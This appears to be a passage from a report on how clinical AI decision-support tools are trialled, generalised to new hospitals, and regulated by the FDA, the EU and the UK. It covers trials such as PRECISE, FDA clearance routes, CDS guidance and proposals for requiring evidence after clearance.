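Across all fields, 70 of the 86 trials reviewed by Han and colleagues reported a favourable main result. That rate overstates the evidence for AI-guided treatment, because more than half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, 37 were in gastroenterology, mostly using software that analyses endoscopy video, and 54 took place at a single centre. Han and colleagues also suspect that researchers with disappointing results were less likely to publish them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal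 Medicine* concludes that these systems "demonstrably change what clinicians do", while the evidence on patient outcomes is much more limited.

### PRECISE, a trial inside the health record

Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe PRECISE, a trial that runs almost entirely within a hospital's record system. It tests whether an algorithm can choose the right intravenous fluid for people with suspected sepsis. Large trials have not consistently shown that balanced fluids, whose salts are closer to those in blood, save more lives than ordinary saline. But when researchers reanalysed earlier data, one group of patients seemed to benefit substantially from balanced fluids.

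The algorithm finds that group from five measurements: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and the two blood pressure readings. It compares them with the typical values of four groups and assigns the patient to the nearest. People in Group D have low blood pressure but otherwise normal readings. The trial works like this:

1. A clinician orders saline for an adult in the emergency department who has had a blood culture.
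2. The record system checks that all five measurements are available and calculates the group.
3. If the patient is in Group D, the system randomly assigns them to usual care or to the alert.
4. In the alert arm, a message asks the clinician to switch to a balanced fluid. The clinician can refuse but has to give a reason.

Before starting, the team ran the algorithm silently on 25 patients and compared the results with calculations done outside the system. Four patients had missing measurements, and the software had filled the gaps with zeros and classified those patients anyway. The team changed the rules to exclude such patients, then checked 25 more and found no errors.

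PRECISE started at six hospitals in the Atlanta area in June 2024 and paused for several months because of a national shortage of fluids. The system screened 361,522 emergency visits and found 8,395 eligible patients. Of these, 2,012 were in Group D, and 982 of them were assigned to usual care and 1,030 to the alert. Clinicians dismissed 26.3% of the alerts, which will dilute any benefit. Morrison and colleagues have not yet reported patient outcomes.

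The trial randomises only flagged patients, so it can show whether the alert helps Group D but not whether balanced fluids would help the other three groups as much. It does not ask for individual consent, which the ethics board allowed because both fluids are routine and the need is urgent. Hospital A could use the same record-system design to test its add-on drug, but it would probably have to get its patients' consent first.

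Randomised trials of AI algorithms are rare. A review by Han and colleagues counts 27 in the United States and 26 in China. Morrison and colleagues cite this review but write that researchers had run only 26 in the United States by 2024. Either US count is far smaller than the number of AI tools that the FDA has cleared.

### Carrying a result to another provider

A trial estimates the difference between two ways of treating particular patients at particular hospitals. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for applying that estimate elsewhere. The paper is about drugs, but the conditions apply equally to model-guided care. Researchers must have measured every characteristic that both changes the benefit and differs between the two places. The trial must have included the kinds of patients to whom the estimate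 will be applied, and the treatment must be the same in both places.

If those conditions hold, there are two main ways to make the calculation, which *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) explains. One is to weight the trial's patients until they resemble the new population. Suppose a trial that randomised everyone had 30% flagged patients and a new hospital has 10%. Each flagged trial patient then counts as a third of a person and each of the others as about 1.3. If the drug lowers the risk by 6 points in flagged patients and 1.7 in the rest, its average benefit falls from 3 points in the trial to about 2.1 at the new hospital. The other way is to fit a model to the trial data that predicts outcomes with and without treatment, then apply it to each patient at the new hospital.

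Both methods can go wrong if the same score corresponds to a different risk at the new hospital. In the example where only 5% of Hospital B's patients relapse, 11% of flagged patients relapse instead of 30%. A drug that prevents a fifth of relapses lowers their risk by about 2 percentage points, so someone who assumed the 6-point benefit still applied would overestimate the gain almost threefold.

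Old trials are also hard to match to current patients. Webster-Clark and colleagues tried to apply a trial's comparison of two breast cancer chemotherapies to 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. The trial's 3,871 women had joined between 2002 and 2010, and 53% of them had no result for HER2, a protein that now guides treatment, so the researchers had to combine "negative" with "unknown". The two groups differed so much in age and HER2 status that weighting could not fully balance their other characteristics.

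No calculation can make up for leaving a group out of a trial entirely. The European warfarin trial had almost no Black patients to give extra weight to. Likewise, if every hospital in a trial had plenty of nurses, the data can't show how the tool would work on a ward that is short of them.

Doctors can also treat patients differently when they are in a trial. G-MINOR was a randomised trial in Michigan of a gene test that helps doctors decide on further treatment after prostate surgery. In *Understanding randomized controlled trial generalizability through an embedded molecular diagnostics trial*, Lewicki, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared its 338 patients with 1,014 similar men treated at the same practices outside the trial. After two years, 84% of the trial's patients had gone without further treatment, compared with 74% of the men outside it. Among men with a high genetic risk,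 the figures were 76% and 44%. The two groups may have differed in ways the records missed, but a gap that wide suggests that doctors responded quite differently to the same result when the patient was in the trial.

PETRUSHKA showed how much a tool's benefit can depend on the care it replaces. The tool made more difference in Brazil and the UK, where the trial took place in primary care, than in Canadian psychiatric clinics. The researchers suggest this is because psychiatrists know more of the available drugs and already tailor their choices. A psychiatric hospital may therefore see less benefit than the trial average, while a rural practice might see more. Cipriani told HCPLive (2026) that external validity is "the big challenge" for such tools.

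### Are trials too slow for models that keep changing?

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to predictive AI. The model may be out of date by the end of a trial, and the surrounding care can change. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, which would have disrupted any sepsis trial then under way. Using a model also distorts the data for retraining it, as would happen if Hospital A recalibrated the relapse score on treated patients.

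Their main example doesn't support the argument very well. They present the first Epic sepsis model as one that got worse over time, but the Michigan study they cite found that it did poorly at a hospital outside its training data, which is a different fault. Many organisations were still using that version in 2025, so a trial begun in 2019 would have finished early enough to be useful to them.

The objection is stronger for models that do change every few months, and researchers have several ways to answer it. Building the trial into the record system, as in PRECISE, removes most of the work of finding and enrolling patients. Researchers must still wait for outcomes, which is a small problem when the outcome is death from sepsis but a large one when it is relapse within a year.

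Another option is a staged randomised rollout, or stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 12 clinics plan to adopt the relapse score, and three start each quarter in random order. For the first three quarters, analysts can compare clinics that have the score with clinics still waiting, which separates the score's effect from other changes in care over the same months. Every clinic ends up with the score, so this design suits a health system that would have introduced it anyway. Its weakness is that the comparison ends when the last clinics start.

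Fosset and colleagues favour adaptive platform trials for models that change often. Under a single protocol, researchers can add a new version as another arm, drop an old one, and stop using the model in any group of patients it seems to harm. This works if patient outcomes differ a lot between versions. If they differed as little as they did between the relapse score and doctors' own choices, even a platform trial would need about 200,000 patients per arm.

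An emulated trial uses existing records instead of new patients. Researchers specify the trial they would like to run, including who could join, when follow-up starts and what each arm receives, then imitate it with patients whose care happened to match one of the arms. Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that goes live in January and is updated in June. A method called the g-formula models how patients' conditions change over time, then simulates deaths with and without the update. Emulated trials are quick, but they share a weakness with any comparison of old records, because doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for treating patients differently.

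If a tool that chooses who gets a drug may be updated later, the best design is probably a trial that randomises all patients to receive the drug or not, whatever their score. Because treatment doesn't depend on the score, researchers can calculate any later version from the data collected at the start and check whether the patients it selects benefited from the drug. A team could test an updated relapse score this way in an afternoon, as long as it didn't use the trial's outcomes to build it. A trial comparing score-guided care with usual care can't be reused in this way, because the old version determined who was treated in the guided group.

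Speed also matters less for small updates. Fosset and colleagues propose that a hospital just keep monitoring the model if calibration drift stays within preset limits and patients are doing as well as before. If the drift might be hurting patients, they recommend a staged rollout of the corrected model. If the disease definition or standard care has changed, they would pause the model and run a full trial. They would let low-risk, externally validated models skip trials, but that exemption shouldn't cover Hospital A because a score that determines who gets a drug is not low-risk.

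### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

DECIDE-AI (2022), one of two reporting guidelines for the step from a silent trial to a full one, covers the first small studies in which clinicians see the output and use it in real care. Researchers following it report how the tool fits into daily work, how clinicians interact with it, and what the team changed during the study. For the relapse score, a 50-patient pilot in one clinic might show that doctors open the score only after they have decided on treatment, and it is much better to learn that before running a trial with 5,900 patients.

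CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state the version of the algorithm, how staff collected the input data, and what happened when data were missing or poor. They should also describe the output, how it contributed to decisions, and what errors the system made. The PRECISE report, for instance, shows that missing measurements exclude a patient. Without that detail, another hospital might repeat the error with the zeros.

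*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence (2024)* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of the checklist's items, though only ten of the trial reports mentioned using it. The algorithm's version was among the details most often missing, and without it a hospital can't tell whether the software it is offered is what the researchers tested.

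## What regulators require and what approval leaves unproved

Hospital A could probably sell the relapse score in the United States without running a trial, and it might not need the FDA's permission. Regulators check that a product is reasonably safe and does what its maker claims. If the maker claims only that the score predicts relapse, evidence of accurate prediction can be enough.

### Similarity to an older device or independent proof

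Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

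Full approval, officially called premarket approval, is harder to get than clearance. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes clearance as a comparison that may include clinical data, whereas full approval relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness.

The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The company has to show that its device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison, but other companies can then use that device as their predicate. ArteraAI Prostate took this route, so the next program that grades prostate cancer risk from biopsy slides may only have to show that it is substantially equivalent to it.

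*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through full approval. Only 368 had any details of a study in their public summaries, and six of those studies were randomised trials. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by 4 September 2026, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*.

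Some devices reach patients without any clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it covered relied entirely on their similarity to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, while 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. Relying on similarity may be reasonable for a program that measures the angle between two bones as well as its predecessor did.

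Similarity is a much weaker argument for a tool that selects treatment. Suppose the FDA authorises a score that picks patients for the add-on drug, based on a randomised trial. A rival then shows that its score predicts relapse equally well. The rival's score may flag different patients, and nobody has tested whether those patients benefit from the drug.

### Decision-support software that needs no review

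In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from the device law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how it reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
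2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses and individual test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not direct or replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance excluded from the exemption any software that produced a risk score for a specific disease. The new version drops that statement. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

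The relapse score looks a lot like that example, though small changes would put it back under review:

| Version of the relapse score | Likely position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Shows a doctor the one-year risk, based on age, earlier relapses, drugs and blood results | Possibly no FDA review |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established link to relapse | Regulated device |
| Also analyses a scan or a biopsy slide | Regulated device |
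| Predicts relapse within the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Gives its recommendation to the patient instead of a doctor | Regulated device |

The first row is marked "possibly" because the FDA expects recommendations to be based on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, while the score's weights come from Hospital A's own records. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't address tools built on proprietary algorithms or new data sources. The guidance also doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or explain how AI products can meet the criteria.

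Whether a tool needs review depends mostly on its input data and on how urgent the decision is. eCARTv5 needs review because it predicts deterioration within 24 hours, and ArteraAI Prostate because it reads images. This seems a poor way to sort tools by risk, because a score that decides who takes a drug for a year may need no review, even though a mistake could lead to a relapse.

The fourth criterion offers some protection. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, which data they used and what the validation studies found. A careful doctor could learn a lot from that description, but nobody at the FDA checks it before the tool goes on sale. The agency warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that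 risk scores can endanger patients without proper validation.

The day after the January revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance had explained how a developer could show that a program's output is accurate and clinically meaningful.

### Guidance for AI devices and changes agreed in advance

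The FDA's main guidance for AI software that counts as a device is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page document, published in January 2025, as advice on managing a product from design to use in the clinic, including its data, risks and user interface. Finishing it was a second-tier task in fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it became a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Companies can follow the draft, but the final version may differ.

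The rules on updates are more settled. A company normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would discourage it from correcting an outdated model. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets the company submit a plan for expected changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it, and what harm it could do. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

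For the relapse score, a plan might allow the company to recalibrate the predicted risks at each new hospital if the hospital has data on at least 100 relapses and the recalibrated score passes a test on other patients. It could also require the company to keep the old version running silently for three months. The plan couldn't extend the score to patients already in relapse, because that would change its intended use. Even a well-written plan covers only how the company will check the software, so if no study showed that patients do better with the first version, those checks won't show that they do better with the updates.

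Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. The FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper in August 2026 and includes drafting guidance on the subject among its priorities for fiscal 2027.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, medical software comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or, if it works on samples such as blood or tissue, usually the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). The maker needs a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. Under the MDR, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The relapse score would therefore need outside review in the EU even if US regulators did not review it.

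European law doesn't require proof that patients do better when doctors use a diagnostic. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) requires evidence that the measurement relates to the disease, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results match the patient's condition. These requirements correspond closely to analytical and clinical validity. According to the regulation's preamble, the benefit of a diagnostic is accurate information, while the patient's final outcome depends on the treatment that follows.

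The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that AI-enabled devices and diagnostics remain in that category after a political agreement in May 2026. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, sets a deadline of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* lists medical devices in the second group, which gives them a year longer than originally planned. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that both dates are now law. Software that triages emergency patients may be an exception because it also appears on the Act's stand-alone list, so its maker should prepare for the earlier date.

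From then on, makers will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. They must also use data that take account of the setting where people will use the system. This data requirement could matter a great deal for a model trained at one hospital, depending on how strictly notified bodies apply it.

Device makers object to having two sets of rules. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, wanted the AI duties built into the MDR and IVDR and complained that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical devices had not. Makers may combine the assessments and paperwork for the two sets of rules. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could remove the high-risk duties from most medical devices, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

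The United Kingdom still regulates devices under rules from 2002 that derive from older EU law and put much medical software in the lowest risk class. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor products on sale and report serious incidents. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the FDA and the MHRA, the UK regulator, discussed new frameworks for generative AI at a Boston conference. NICE's evidence standards are separate, and a company can lawfully sell a product that doesn't meet them.

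### Tools a hospital builds for itself

For decades the FDA mostly left alone laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have gradually applied device requirements to them. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. In September 2025 the FDA formally reversed the rule. Federal laboratory standards still apply, but they cover the quality of the laboratory's work, not whether patients benefit from the results.

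An American doctor can order a version of the Artera test that predicts benefit from hormone therapy, even though the FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate covers only prognosis. This is possible partly because Artera has offered its test as a service of its own laboratory.

The relapse score uses health records and isn't a laboratory test, so the ruling doesn't directly protect it. Hospital A can use the score freely if it meets the four decision-support criteria; otherwise, its legal position is unclear. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

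The EU has an explicit exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, in Article 5(5) of both the MDR and the IVDR. The hospital must have a quality management system, document the device, publish a declaration about it and review its experience of using it. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, although for diagnostics this condition applies only from the end of 2030. Because no notified body has to assess an in-house device, the AI Act's high-risk duties normally don't apply to it.

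If Hospital A gives the score to Hospital B for free, US requirements don't change as long as the score is exempt decision support. Otherwise, Hospital A is distributing a device and needs FDA authorisation. A laboratory-developed test can't be transferred, because by definition a single laboratory designs and runs it, but Hospital B can send samples to Hospital A's laboratory.

In the EU, the exemption ends when the device passes to another legal entity. Hospital A would then have to become a manufacturer and get a CE mark. Two hospitals in the same legal entity can share the device.

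Requiring a new review when a model moves to a new provider makes sense, because models often fail there. But if the rule legally prevents Hospital B from using Hospital A's score, Hospital B may build its own from 50 relapses, and that model would probably be worse than a recalibrated copy of Hospital A's.

### What the count of 1,357 devices shows

The figures of 34 and three that Shroff reported come from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026). The researchers listed every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices and looked for papers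 that reported those trials.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was accuracy or another indirect measure. A main outcome counted as patient-centred if it concerned survival, serious illness, return to hospital, quality of life, symptoms or ability to function. Only three trials concerned treatment decisions, the use that matters most for precision medicine. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nine of the 34 reported results for any patient subgroup.

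The count could be off in either direction. The researchers describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four retrospective ones. They could also miss a trial that a university ran after clearance, since the FDA's summary wouldn't mention it and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. Companies may also hold unpublished results. Three is therefore probably an undercount, though it would take many missing trials to change the overall picture.

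A larger problem is that many of the devices, 1,059 of which are for radiology, may not need an outcome study. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't record each device's claim, its risk class or how independently it acts, so nobody can calculate from their data what share of the devices that needed an outcome study had one. They also didn't include a comparison group of devices without AI, many of which reach the market through the same 510(k) route.

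The study therefore shows that FDA authorisation is very weak evidence that a device improves patient outcomes, so Hospital A can't assume that a cleared competitor to its score has passed an outcome trial. The study doesn't show that the 1,354 devices are useless or that the FDA broke its own rules.

### What payers and accreditors ask

Insurers can ask for more than regulators do. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, can pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". MolDX, a programme that reviews molecular tests for Medicare in much of the country, assesses their analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility. Triple-S, an insurer in Puerto Rico, judges genetic panels for cancer by whether patients live longer. Its policy cites a randomised trial in which choosing drugs with an expanded panel did not delay the cancer's progression compared with standard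 treatment. These panels aren't AI, but whether patients live longer is also a question for an AI score that picks a drug.

Payers don't consistently require evidence that a device improves outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that insurers cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of such evidence, which rewards clearance more than benefit. Hospitals also pay for a lot of software from their own budgets, so no insurer reviews it.

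The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 together with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It covers seven areas:

- policies and governance;
- patient privacy and transparency;
- data security;
- continuing quality monitoring;
- confidential reporting of safety events;
- assessment of risk and bias;
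- staff training.

Under voluntary guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they can validate it on local patients. The guidance doesn't call for a trial showing that patients benefit. It would encourage a hospital to test the tool locally and plan how to monitor it, which is more than the FDA requires of buyers.

Provider groups have lobbied the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That argument is fair for the design of a model, but a developer can't see that a hospital's laboratory has changed its blood analyser, so the hospital still has to do some of the checking.

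### Lighter entry with later evidence

Supporters of lighter rules argue that strict ones keep useful tools from patients. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access, discourage investment and favour foreign competitors. The better argument is that a trial before authorisation tests one version at a few hospitals, and its result may not hold for the next version or the next hospital. Evidence from routine use would cover later versions and other hospitals.

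Often, no further evidence appears after clearance. Of the 34 devices linked to a trial, only 12 had posted results. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, start-ups have little reason to pay for a trial after clearance because investors value clearance more than proof of benefit. Once a device is in routine use, fewer patients also remain for a comparison group. Early entry carries risk too. In an earlier analysis cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, 6% of 950 cleared AI devices had been recalled, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

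Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of testing. Before clearance, a developer would test the model on past data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, the developer would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinics. After clearance, the developer would have to run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to them.

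The order is sensible, but the required number of patients should depend on the claim being tested, not be fixed in advance. For the relapse score, 2,000 patients would be enough for a trial that randomises only flagged patients, but far too few for a trial comparing score-guided care with usual care.

Later evidence also needs an enforceable deadline, and accelerated approval for drugs is a useful model. The FDA can approve a promising drug on the basis of an indirect measure, require a trial to confirm the benefit, and withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't run it. A similar rule for AI would allow Hospital A's score to be used while a randomised trial was under way, and end its authorisation if no result arrived by an agreed date.

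Such a rule should apply only where an error could seriously affect treatment. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, an approach the Chamber supports in principle. By that standard, the relapse score would need a trial, even though it uses only ordinary health records.
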